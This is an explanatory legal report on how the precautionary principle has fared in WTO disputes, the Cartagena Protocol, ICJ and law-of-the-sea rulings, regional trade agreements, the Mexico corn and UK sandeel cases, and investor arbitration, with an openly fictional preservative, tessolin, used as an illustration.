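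The panel did not have to go that far, because none of the three complainants had joined the Protocol and the EU would have lost on either meaning of "the parties". The panel also expressly left open what a panel may do when every country in the dispute belongs to the other treaty and they all want it considered. The blog post *WTO and MEAs* (2007) suggests that the panel was "very happy" to avoid that question. In 2011, in a case about subsidies to Airbus, the Appellate Body took a less strict approach. It called for balancing respect for a member's other international obligations against a consistent reading of WTO law for all members, but it did not settle what "the parties" means.

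On either reading, the exporting countries with the most to lose from a treaty's precautionary clause can largely avoid its effect in the WTO by not joining the treaty.

### After the ruling

The EU did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report in November 2006. In early 2008 the EU reported good progress in technical talks with the three complainants, according to the WTO (2008). Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular meetings on biotechnology. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then put the request on hold. In 2025 the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, still listed the dispute as "Pending".

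The EU went on to approve many modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but its farmers have grown very few. In 2015 it changed its law to let member states ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects. They no longer had to claim that the crop was dangerous, a claim they had failed to support before the panel. More than half of the member states used the new power within months.

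### The Protocol in use

The Protocol had 173 parties in February 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026*, 2026), the same number as in 2020. The United States, Canada and Argentina are still outside it, but Brazil, the largest exporter of soybeans, is a party, so the Protocol covers a large part of the trade in modified crops.

Importing countries have used their freedom in different ways. Many approve modified grain routinely. Peru, where farmers first domesticated the potato, banned imports of modified seed for planting in 2011 and has extended the ban to 2035. Kenya, the first country to sign the Protocol, banned imports of modified food in November 2012, weeks after a French study reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later because its results were inconclusive, but Kenya kept the ban until October 2022, when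 it lifted it during a severe drought. Opponents then went to court to restore it. The Protocol did not require Kenya to reconsider the ban after the retraction, because exporters can request a review only of decisions on seed. A WTO panel applying Article 5.7 would probably have found that ten years was too long to keep the ban.

Refusing grain can also do harm. In 2002, before the Protocol came into force, Zambia cited precaution when it refused American food aid containing modified maize, although more than two million of its people were short of food. Some neighbouring countries accepted the maize once it had been milled. Milled maize is no longer a living modified organism and cannot grow, so it could not spread modified genes to local crops.

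No government appears to have brought a formal dispute under the Protocol. One reason is that the countries most likely to complain do not belong to it and can use trade agreements instead, as the United States did over Mexico's restrictions on modified corn. Another is that the Protocol relies on the dispute rules of the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which arbitration or a court case requires both sides' consent. Without that consent, either side can ask only for conciliation, which produces a non-binding proposal. The Protocol also has a compliance committee, but much of the parties' attention to compliance has gone to administrative duties. In a 2022 decision, for example, they reminded one another to appoint national contact points.

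The parties also adopted a supplementary agreement on liability in 2010. It came into force in 2018 and requires its members to make whoever controls a modified organism respond to any damage it causes. The parties have found it harder to agree on how to assess new kinds of organism, and engineered gene drives are the most difficult case. These are genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so a few released mosquitoes could alter a whole wild population. Even a small field trial might therefore be impossible to reverse, but without one the assessors lack the evidence they would normally use.

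In 2018 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol set up a process for choosing which topics need further guidance, and experts have since written voluntary guidance on gene drives. Some countries have resisted further guidance, and Third World Network, an advocacy group, complained that it would be "a shame" for them to block voluntary guidance that others want. At their 2024 meeting, the parties asked for online discussions, a new expert group and training in how to assess gene drives. They adopted a further decision on risk assessment in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

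## International courts and customary law, 1995 to 2025

The Cartagena Protocol binds only the countries that joined it, and several large exporters of modified crops did not. If precaution were customary international law, it would bind them anyway. The WTO Appellate Body declined to decide in 1998 whether it is, and the panel in the modified crops case also left the question open. Since 1995 governments have raised it in other courts, mostly in disputes over a neighbour's dam, factory or fishing fleet.

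### Nuclear tests and a dam on the Danube

In 1995 New Zealand went to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, over French plans to test nuclear weapons under Pacific atolls. It argued that precaution required France to show beforehand that the tests were safe. The Court dismissed the case by 12 votes to 3 without ruling on this argument, because New Zealand was trying to reopen a 1974 case about tests in the atmosphere. One dissenting judge, Geoffrey Palmer, thought precaution might already be customary law.

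The next case, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, concerned a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to dam the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992 because it feared damage to Budapest's drinking water and to wetlands along the river. It pleaded necessity, a customary rule that excuses a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril".

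The Court agreed that the environment can be an essential interest, and that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain. But it found that the dangers Hungary feared were uncertain, and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the water. In September 1997 the Court held that Hungary had no right to abandon the works or end the treaty. It did not decide whether precaution was customary law, though it told both countries to take new environmental standards into account when they carried out the treaty.

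Hungary pleaded necessity to excuse breaking a treaty over an uncertain danger, but that plea requires something close to certainty. The judgment therefore does not reject precaution as a reason to act, though a government that broke a trade agreement over a suspected danger would face the same obstacle if it pleaded necessity.

### Tuna catches

Japan, Australia and New Zealand share the southern bluefin tuna fishery under a 1993 convention that sets national quotas. In 1998 Japan began catching extra fish in what it called an experimental programme. The three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever but disagreed about whether it was recovering. Australia and New Zealand requested an emergency order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the UN's 1982 law of the sea convention.

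In August 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Australia, Japan and New Zealand to keep their catches of southern bluefin tuna within the last agreed quotas, although it acknowledged that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. Japan had to count its experimental catch against its quota. The tribunal reasoned that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock.

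The order, often cited as an example of precaution, was a temporary measure of the kind courts use to prevent damage before they have heard a case in full. Judge Tullio Treves wrote that caution is inherent in such orders, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether precaution was customary law. A year later an arbitral tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order. No court ruled on whether Japan's programme was lawful. In 2006 Japan accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes, about half its old one, after reviews suggested that its fleet had been catching far more than it was allowed.

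The same words, "prudence and caution", led to a much weaker order in 2001. Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, and argued that Britain had to prove the plant safe. The tribunal saw no urgent need to stop the plant, but held that prudence and caution required the two countries to exchange information about the risks.

### The burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*

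Uruguay authorised a large pulp mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina sued in the ICJ under the two countries' 1975 treaty on the river. It argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill would not cause significant damage.

The Court disagreed in April 2010. It accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that the approach did not therefore operate as a "reversal of the burden of proof" (paragraph 164). Argentina had to prove its claims about pollution, and it failed. Argentina did prove that Uruguay had not notified it properly before authorising the mill, but the Court considered declaring this breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

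The Court also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial project could do significant harm across a border. A neighbouring state that alleges harm must still prove it, but the state that hosts the project has to investigate the risk first. This helps the neighbour because a failure to investigate is much easier to prove than pollution.

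### Mining the deep seabed

Companies may explore for minerals on the international seabed only if a state sponsors them. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority, which issues the exploration contracts, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal what sponsoring states must do. The Authority's regulations already required these states to apply the precautionary approach. In its opinion of February 2011, the Chamber held that this requirement made Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration binding on them.

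The Chamber also called precaution "an integral part" of the sponsoring states' due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply (paragraph 131). Due diligence is the care a state must take to prevent serious harm from activities under its control. A state breaches this duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is insufficient. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement permits a government to act on insufficient evidence but does not require it to.

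The Chamber was more careful about customary law. It observed that many treaties had adopted wording like Principle 15 and that this had started a "trend" towards making precaution customary (paragraph 135), but it did not say that the trend was complete.

### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

A group of small island states asked the law of the sea tribunal what the 1982 convention requires of states on climate change. In May 2024 the tribunal answered that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must take all necessary measures to control them, under a "stringent" standard of due diligence. It said states must apply the precautionary approach where scientific certainty is lacking. The convention never mentions precaution, but the tribunal found it implicit in the definition of pollution, which includes substances likely to do harm. The tribunal was interpreting one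 treaty, which some states, including the United States, have not joined.

The ICJ's unanimous opinion of 23 July 2025 covers every state. It answers the UN General Assembly's question about what international law as a whole requires on climate change. The opinion identifies two relevant customary duties: to prevent significant harm to the environment, and to cooperate in protecting it (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The Court found that customary duties apply alongside the climate treaties, rejecting some large emitters' argument that only the treaties applied. Foster (2025) points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the United States therefore remains bound by custom after leaving the Paris Agreement.

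The Court treated precaution, along with sustainable development and equity, as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying the rules, rather than listing it among the customary duties (paragraph 161). This still raised precaution's status. The Court refused the same status to the polluter-pays principle, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them (paragraph 160).

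Advisory opinions are not binding. Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025), in *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*, call the label "non-binding" misleading because the opinions state what binding law requires and a court in a later dispute will start from them. The opinions are likely to have that influence, but a government that disputes the Court's view of custom can still argue against it in a later case.

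### Paragraphs 293 and 294

The Court explains what precaution does in two paragraphs about due diligence. Under paragraph 293, states are required to take appropriate preventive measures where there is "reliable scientific evidence" of a risk of significant harm. Where the science is uncertain, they "should also not refrain from or delay" prevention. The Court then repeats the second sentence of Principle 15, including its threshold of serious or irreversible damage and its reference to cost-effective measures. Because the verb changes from "are required to" to "should", this paragraph could be read on its own as advice.

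Paragraph 294 is firmer. The Court agreed with the 2011 seabed opinion that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks, and that "in that sense" precaution is an integral part of due diligence. The Chamber's reasoning concerned states that sponsor mining, and the Court extended it to every state's duty to prevent significant environmental harm. It concluded that precaution, "where applicable, guides States in the determination of the required standard of conduct" under that duty.

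Suppose the tessolin factory discharges waste into a river that flows into another country, and the only evidence that the waste kills fish is one laboratory study. The government that licenses the factory could not dismiss its neighbour's concerns merely because there is only one study. It would have to investigate the risk, because due diligence also requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need (paragraph 283), and it might have to limit the discharge in the meantime. But it would not have to guarantee that no fish died, since due diligence requires proper efforts, not success. A poor country may have to do less than a rich one.

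The neighbour could establish a breach without showing that the waste had killed any fish. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée stresses this in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). Earlier ICJ judgments had seemed to suggest that a state broke the duty of prevention only if harm followed. The Court now says that failing to take appropriate action can be unlawful "whether that act causes harm or not" (paragraph 433). Proof of harm still matters if the neighbour wants compensation.

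### What "where applicable" means

The Court did not explain the words "where applicable". In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, Foster reads the opinion broadly, as applying precaution whenever the science is uncertain. Paragraph 293 supports this reading, because its sentence on delay contains no other condition. But on this reading, "where applicable" adds very little.

Brunnée connects the passage with threats of serious or irreversible harm, which suggests that precaution applies only when a threat passes the threshold in Principle 15. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, has explained that "significant" harm, a lower threshold, is more than detectable but need not be serious. If tessolin waste might reduce a neighbour's fish catch by a tenth for two seasons, the harm could be significant without being serious or irreversible. The factory's government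 would have to act if the evidence was reliable, but perhaps not if there was only a single worrying study.

The Court does not seem to make precaution depend on the climate treaties, since paragraph 294 of its opinion discusses precaution in connection with a customary duty that exists independently of them. A government that wanted to limit the opinion could still argue that precaution applies only where a treaty provides for it, because all of the Court's guiding principles also appear in the climate treaties, as Foster notes in *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR*. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog proposes another source for precaution, the "general principles of law" that the ICJ's Statute lists separately from treaties and custom, but concedes that the Court did not refer to that provision.

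The threshold reading fits the text best, because the Court quotes Principle 15 immediately before it reaches its conclusion. None of the readings makes precaution a customary rule in its own right. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, reviews the customary obligations the Court identified, and precaution is not among them. Mayer also finds the content of the duty of prevention unclear. He suggests that courts will look for signs of diligence, such as impact assessments and consistent policies, and presume a breach if a state repeatedly fails to take the expected steps.

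Precaution now applies to states that never signed a precautionary clause, but only as part of the duty to prevent environmental harm. That makes it harder for states to avoid. The United States has long denied that precaution is customary law, and could claim to be exempt as a persistent objector. But governments generally accept the duty of prevention, so the United States would have to argue that it accepts the duty but rejects part of the standard for judging compliance.

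There are two reasons not to overstate how much the Court settled. First, Verfassungsblog observes that many earlier ICJ rulings established custom by carefully examining what states do and whether they regard it as law, while this opinion clarifies the content of existing duties. The Court did not present evidence of state practice or legal belief for precaution in paragraphs 293 and 294. Second, the Court did not need precaution to reach its result, because it considered the risk from climate change "indisputably established" (paragraph 137). No international court has yet used paragraphs 293 and 294 to decide a dispute in which the danger was in doubt.

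The opinion does not clearly change the burden of proof either. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, wonders whether paragraph 315 hints at a reversal, since it puts the "full burden" of showing compliance on a state that neither joins the climate treaties nor cooperates in an equivalent way. But the state bears that burden because it stays outside a common effort, not because the science is uncertain, and the Court did not withdraw its holding in *Pulp Mills*.

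### Harm that is not environmental

The duty to prevent harm originated outside environmental law. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The ICJ held Albania responsible because it had known of the mines and given no warning. The Court said a state must not "knowingly" let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In 2007 it applied due diligence to the duty to prevent genocide, which arises once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The 2025 opinion cites both cases.

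The ICJ did not extend precaution beyond environmental harm. Paragraph 294 places precaution "under the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment", and Principle 15 begins "In order to protect the environment". The older cases outside environmental law required actual knowledge or a serious risk, which is more than a plausible indication of harm. One could argue that due diligence is a single standard, that precaution is an integral part of it, and that states must therefore heed plausible indications of any grave harm they might cause one another. The argument for an existing duty to regulate AI depends on a step of this kind.

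Some threats to people do fall within the environmental duty, because the Court has long said that the environment includes the living space and health of human beings. The duty would cover tessolin that reaches a neighbouring country's drinking water through a river, but tumours from tessolin in exported bread would be much harder to bring under it. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on prevention are somewhat broader, since they cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. But they apply only to activities that cause harm across borders through their physical consequences, such as an explosion or a leak, and they never became a treaty.

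### A duty to act and permission to restrict trade

All these rulings concern what a state must do about activities under its own control. A government that bans imports is usually restricting a product from a factory or farm that another state controls. Even if the country with the tessolin factory must limit its discharges into a shared river, it does not follow that a distant country may refuse grain treated with tessolin.

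The ICJ did not address that question. It mentioned trade law only as a field that might be relevant in some circumstances, and left it out of its list of the most directly relevant law (paragraph 173). But it endorsed the general principle that rules on the same subject should, as far as possible, be interpreted as creating compatible obligations (paragraph 165). A WTO member could try to rely on that principle. The modified crops panel objected that the Cartagena Protocol did not bind every WTO member, but this objection is much weaker against a customary duty.

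A tribunal can take a rule into account without letting it prevail. In the hormones case, precaution did not override the required risk assessment. A duty of due diligence also gives a government little reason to skip one, because the ICJ treated assessing risks as part of that duty in its 2025 opinion (paragraphs 295 to 298). A government could more plausibly use the opinion to support a cautious reading of the evidence in an assessment it had already done. Its case would be strongest if restricting trade were the only way to control harm from activities on its own territory, such as the use of an imported pesticide near a shared river. No tribunal has decided such a case based on the customary duty.

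## Trade agreements and disputes, 2016 to 2026

A government that wanted to use the ICJ's climate opinion in a trade dispute might never get a final ruling from the WTO. Members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States opposed the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Some of the most important recent disputes over precaution have therefore taken place under regional and bilateral agreements.

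### Appeals that nobody can hear

In September 2026, the United States blocked the selection of new WTO Appellate Body judges for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. On 24 November, Colombia proposed the selection again on behalf of 132 members, and the United States blocked it for the 102nd time. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

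WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

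Suppose a panel ruled against a ban on tessolin, the fictional grain preservative. The importing government could appeal and keep the ban, and the exporting country would not get permission to retaliate. But cautious governments have also lost some protection, because the Appellate Body can no longer reverse panels that are too strict with them, as it did for Europe over hormones in 2008 and for Korea over fish in 2019.

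The exporting country may also retaliate without permission. The EU changed its law in 2021 to allow countermeasures when an opponent blocks a case by appealing. The United States often relies on its own investigations. Two of these were followed by American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and Brazil asked for a WTO panel on the duties in November 2026.

Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators, whose awards are binding. The EU, Canada, China, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Britain take part, but the United States does not. The arrangement could therefore cover a new Canadian complaint about the EU's hormone ban, but not an American one.

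### Precautionary clauses in recent trade agreements

The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in October 2016. Its environment chapter repeats the second sentence of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration almost word for word, and a similar clause covers dangers to workers. Neither clause covers food safety, where the two sides reaffirmed their rights and obligations under the SPS Agreement. That kept the rules under which Canada had won the hormones case, so Canada conceded nothing on food safety.

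European critics feared that the EU's trade agreement with Canada would weaken precaution. The two sides responded with a joint statement reaffirming the commitments on precaution they had made in other international agreements. The statement added little, because they had disagreed for years about what those commitments required.

The main precautionary clause in the 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the EU and Britain goes further, covering human health as well as the environment. It applies when there are "reasonable grounds for concern" about potential threats of serious or irreversible damage, a test that combines the OSPAR Convention's standard of evidence with the Rio Declaration's threshold of harm. The clause uses the term "precautionary approach", which, according to a footnote, means the precautionary principle inside the EU.

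In January 2026 the EU signed an agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. Its precautionary clause allows a government to act when the evidence is "insufficient or inconclusive". "Inconclusive" covers scientific uncertainty, which Japan could not rely on under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement in the apples case. If two sound studies disagreed about whether tessolin dust harms workers in grain stores, a government could use the Mercosur clause to restrict tessolin. The government would have to look for better evidence and review the restriction periodically. It could not use the clause to protect people who eat bread made from the grain, because the clause covers only safety at work and serious environmental damage in the government's own territory.

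The agreements' ordinary arbitration does not cover the chapters that contain the Canadian and Mercosur clauses. A panel of experts can report on a dispute under these chapters, but the winning party cannot retaliate. These limits may matter less than they seem, because a government would mostly cite the clauses in its own defence, and arbitrators hearing a claim under another chapter could use the clauses to interpret that chapter.

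The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, requires governments to base food safety restrictions on international standards or on a risk assessment, which they must document and open to comment from the other parties. They may adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is insufficient, but must then obtain the missing information, complete a risk assessment and review the measure in light of it. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement also requires a review but does not expressly require a completed assessment.

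| Agreement | Subject of the clause | When it applies | What it allows or requires | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–Canada | Environment, with a similar clause on safety at work | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | No delay for lack of full certainty | Cost-effectiveness |
| EU–Britain, general clause | Environment and human health | Reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible damage | Lack of full certainty must not prevent action | Measures must be appropriate |
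| EU–Britain, fisheries | Fish stocks and their environment | Lack of adequate scientific information | No delay in managing fisheries for that reason | Governments need only "have regard" to the approach |
| EU–Mercosur | Environment and safety at work | Insufficient or inconclusive evidence and a risk of harm | Precautionary measures | Further research and periodic review |
| USMCA | Food safety, animal and plant health | Insufficient evidence | Provisional measures | Further research, a completed risk assessment and review |

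### Mexico's corn decree

Farmers first domesticated corn in what is now Mexico, and many Mexicans eat it every day, often as tortillas. The government of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador planned to phase out genetically modified corn and the weedkiller glyphosate by 2024. On 13 February 2023, it replaced that plan with a new decree that banned modified corn in dough and tortillas immediately and told regulators to revoke existing authorisations. The decree also told government agencies to replace modified corn gradually in animal feed and other foods, but set no date.

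Mexico is the largest foreign market for American corn and bought $5.6 billion of it in 2024, according to the USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025). Most of the corn was for animals, so the immediate ban affected only a small part of this trade, but the gradual replacement threatened the rest. In August 2023 the United States asked for a panel under the USMCA. Mexico belongs to the Cartagena Protocol and the United States does not, so Mexico could not invoke the Protocol's precautionary clauses as law binding both countries.

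On 20 December 2024 the panel upheld all seven American claims. It found that Mexico had broken these duties:

- to base its measures on international standards or an appropriate risk assessment (Article 9.6.3)
- to conduct a risk assessment that takes international guidance into account (Article 9.6.8)
- to document the assessment and let the other parties comment (Article 9.6.7)
- to base its measures on relevant scientific principles (Article 9.6.6(b))
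- to restrict products only as far as necessary to protect life or health (Article 9.6.6(a))
- to restrict trade no more than its chosen level of protection requires (Article 9.6.10)
- not to prohibit or restrict imports from another party (Article 2.11)

Mexico argued that it would tolerate no risk from modified corn, partly because its people eat so much corn. The panel accepted that a government may aim for zero risk (paragraph 181), but held that a government with that goal still needs a risk assessment. Treat (2025), in *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity*, calls the acceptance of a zero-risk goal "a win for the precautionary principle", although WTO rulings had long allowed the same goal. The analysis comes from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group that had supported Mexico in the case.

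Mexico relied on a 2020 scientific dossier and a database of research. The panel described the dossier as little more than a summary of selected materials, and the database as "a collection of materials without any analysis of their contents" (paragraph 195). Neither identified a specific hazard, estimated human exposure to it or explained how the government had weighed the studies (paragraph 196). Mexico also had not explained why the studies its regulators had relied on to authorise modified corn under a 2005 biosafety law were no longer adequate. A government that banned tessolin would likewise gain little by giving such a panel rat studies without any analysis.

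### Why precaution did not save the decree

Mexico argued that its plan to replace genetically modified corn in feed and other foods was provisional, because future studies would determine whether the plan went ahead. The panel found nothing in the decree to show that the plan was temporary, and considered the precautionary principle irrelevant to that question (paragraphs 118 and 119).

Mexico also argued that it should not have to let people eat modified corn directly while it waited for evidence of long-term harm (paragraph 222). The panel replied that neither the decree nor its supporting documents described the tortilla ban as precautionary or as temporary until further research (paragraph 224). It held that the precautionary principle "does not authorize a Party to sidestep the specific duty" to limit a restriction to what is necessary (paragraph 225). It also held that precaution could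 not justify replacing every type of modified corn without distinguishing between them, when Mexico had already authorised some (paragraph 226).

The decree could have met some of these objections by citing the precautionary principle, setting a date for review and commissioning research on people who eat a lot of corn. But Mexico would still have had to show that there was too little evidence for a risk assessment, and its earlier authorisations suggested that there was enough. Six European governments had lost on much the same point in the modified crops case of 2006, because the EU's own scientists had assessed the crops favourably.

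The panel found that Mexico's decree had no basis in scientific principles (paragraph 202), went further than necessary (paragraph 220) and restricted trade too much (paragraph 236), each time because Mexico had no risk assessment. None of the articles that impose these three requirements mentions risk assessment. Critics object that the panel turned one procedural failure into several substantive breaches, and so gave risk assessment more weight than the negotiators had given it.

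The panel has a good answer to the criticism on necessity, because nobody can tell whether a ban is broader than the danger without first describing the danger. WTO tribunals had also treated the lack of a risk assessment as a sign that a measure had no scientific basis. The criticism is more convincing on trade restriction. A government that brings a WTO complaint normally has to identify a milder measure that would achieve the same goal, as Japan tried to do in the dispute over Korea's fish ban, and the lack of a risk assessment does not show that such a measure exists. Mexico could not ask a higher tribunal to consider the point because the USMCA has no appeals.

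Mexico also invoked exceptions for public morals, exhaustible natural resources and Indigenous peoples' legal rights. It argued that modified corn could cross with the native varieties that Indigenous and farming communities have bred for generations. The panel accepted that Mexico may protect native corn for the sake of those communities. But it noted that ordinary hybrid corn can also cross with native varieties, and that the decree did not address this.

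The panel came close to demanding proof of harm when it rejected Mexico's use of the public morals exception. It said that Mexico presumed modified corn was wrong but had "failed to prove its harmfulness", through a risk assessment or otherwise (paragraph 296). A government that relies on an exception normally has to show that it applies, so the burden of proof was on Mexico at this stage. A challenger that first wins on the lack of a risk assessment may therefore get something like a proof-of-harm test, because the other side then has to rely on exceptions.

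The United States did not have to show that it had lost any sales. Mexico imported record amounts of American corn in 2023 and 2024, and had not begun to replace it in animal feed. The panel held that the plan to do so could still affect trade because it "sends a powerful signal to the market" (paragraph 116). Governments often announce precautions early to give companies time to adapt, and under the panel's reading, another country can bring a complaint based on the announcement alone.

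### Mexico's response

The panel recommended a risk assessment, which Mexico could have used to justify a new restriction. Instead, Mexico declared the disputed provisions ineffective on 6 February 2025, less than 18 months after the United States asked for a panel.

Mexico faced other pressures besides the ruling. Without a settlement, the United States could have suspended trade benefits of equivalent effect, according to the Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report*. President Donald Trump had also ordered a 25 per cent tariff on Mexican goods on 1 February, over migration and drugs, and postponed it two days later. It is hard to know whether Mexico would have given in as quickly without that threat.

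In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified corn. The amendment does not ban imports, which the United States had brought the panel case to protect.

### Britain's sandeel ban

Sandeels are small, thin fish that kittiwakes, puffins and other seabirds eat. European boats, mostly Danish, catch them to make fishmeal and oil. In March 2024 Britain closed its part of the North Sea to all sandeel fishing, to leave more food for seabirds and other predators. The British government decided for English waters and the Scottish government for Scottish waters.

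The EU took Britain to arbitration in the first case under their 2020 agreement, which requires fisheries measures to be based on the "best available scientific advice". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) interprets this as advice that is objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous. The advice need only be the best available, but this includes advice that the government could reasonably have obtained. The restriction must also have a rational or objective relationship to the advice.

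A challenger can show that better advice was available, or that the government's advice was "irredeemably flawed". To show the latter, it does not have to produce rival research, but the flaws must be very clear. The tribunal also refused to settle scientific controversies or give its own advice. The Appellate Body had given WTO panels similar instructions in 2008.

Three British public bodies had used a computer model of the North Sea food web to advise on the closure of English waters. The model predicted that ending sandeel fishing in British waters would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7 per cent. The EU criticised it on several grounds:

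- **The size of the catch.** The model may have assumed that too much of the catch came from British waters. On the lowest assumption in the advice, the predicted gain for seabirds was 4 per cent. The tribunal agreed that the advice appeared to overestimate the benefit, but did not think this was enough to discredit it.
- **The age of the fish.** The model treated all sandeels alike, although some seabirds feed their chicks young fish that the boats do not target. The tribunal found that the data needed to separate the age groups were not reasonably obtainable in a usable form.
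- **The types of seabird.** The advice combined the results for diving and surface-feeding birds. The tribunal found this difficult to understand, but it did not change the predicted total.
- **The location of predators.** The model spread them evenly across the North Sea. The EU considered this probably the most important flaw, but did not show that Britain had the data to correct it.

The tribunal found that Britain had based the ban on the best available scientific advice. The British scientists had stated their method and listed some of the weaknesses that the EU later criticised. Their analysis passed despite being imperfect, whereas Mexico's dossier had failed because it contained almost no analysis. The legal tests also differed, since the USMCA required a risk assessment and the agreement with the EU did not.

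### What the tribunal said about precaution and proportionality

In the sandeel case, the EU argued for a narrow reading of precaution. Under the agreement's fisheries clause, the "absence of adequate scientific information" does not justify delay in protecting fish and their environment. Britain argued that the clause would justify the ban even if the scientific advice was inadequate. The EU replied that a government cannot fall back on precaution when it has failed to get advice it could reasonably have obtained. Britain conceded part of this point, accepting that a government could not in good faith rely on precaution if it had chosen not to seek readily available information.

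The tribunal agreed that the precautionary approach can apply both when scientific information leaves uncertainty and when there is not enough adequate information. This is broader than the WTO's Article 5.7, which covers only the second situation. The tribunal found the advice good enough, so it did not need to decide whether precaution can make up for poor advice.

Britain lost on proportionality, but only for English waters. The agreement lists proportionality among the principles to which each side must "have regard", so the tribunal examined whether the decision-makers had taken it into account, including how they had weighed the benefits against the costs and whether they had considered alternatives. It held that the Scottish decision was proportionate and that neither closure was discriminatory, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty*. It ruled against the decision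 on English waters because the government had not properly weighed the impact of taking away access that the agreement guaranteed to EU boats until June 2026.

The two sides described the result differently. A European Commission summary in EU Reporter (2025) emphasises that Britain had breached its duty to give EU vessels full access and had to comply immediately. The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* calls the problem a "procedural error" and denies that Britain is legally obliged to reopen English waters. The British reading is plausible, because a government that failed to weigh the costs can weigh them properly and still reach the same decision. The EU's courts left a similar possibility open after annulling the titanium dioxide classification.

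The case suggests that a cautious government may justify a restriction with sound but imperfect science, provided it also records the burden the restriction will place on others. The Scottish government had done so, and its ban remained fully in place.

### Claims by foreign investors

Only governments could bring the corn and sandeel cases, but many trade and investment treaties also let a foreign company take a government to arbitration and claim compensation. One such claim, *Eco Oro v Colombia*, arose from an environmental precaution.

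Eco Oro, a Canadian company, had a concession to mine gold in Santurbán, high in the Colombian Andes. Part of the site is páramo, a fragile ecosystem above the tree line that supplies water to cities below. In 2010, Colombia banned mining in páramos but exempted some existing projects. Its Constitutional Court struck down the exemptions in February 2016, and the government then withdrew Eco Oro's rights over about half the concession. The company sued under the free trade agreement between Canada and Colombia.

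In September 2021 a majority of the tribunal rejected the claim that Colombia had expropriated the company's investment. It accepted that the ban was a genuine and non-discriminatory way to protect the environment, a field in which Colombian law requires officials to apply the precautionary principle. But a different majority found that Colombia had denied Eco Oro the agreement's minimum standard of treatment, because officials had been inconsistent for years about where the páramo began and whether the company could mine there. Philippe Sands, one of the three arbitrators, dissented on this point.

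The agreement had an exception for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Colombia argued that a government owes no compensation for a measure covered by the exception, and Canada agreed, even though the claimant was Canadian. The tribunal held instead that the exception lets a government adopt and enforce the measure but does not free it from compensating an investor whose rights it has breached.

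Eco Oro had claimed nearly $700 million, but in July 2024 the tribunal awarded it nothing because the company had not proved its loss. Earlier that year, another tribunal had dismissed a claim by Red Eagle, a second Canadian company with mining interests in Santurbán. Colombia therefore kept its ban without paying damages, although it had to defend itself for years.

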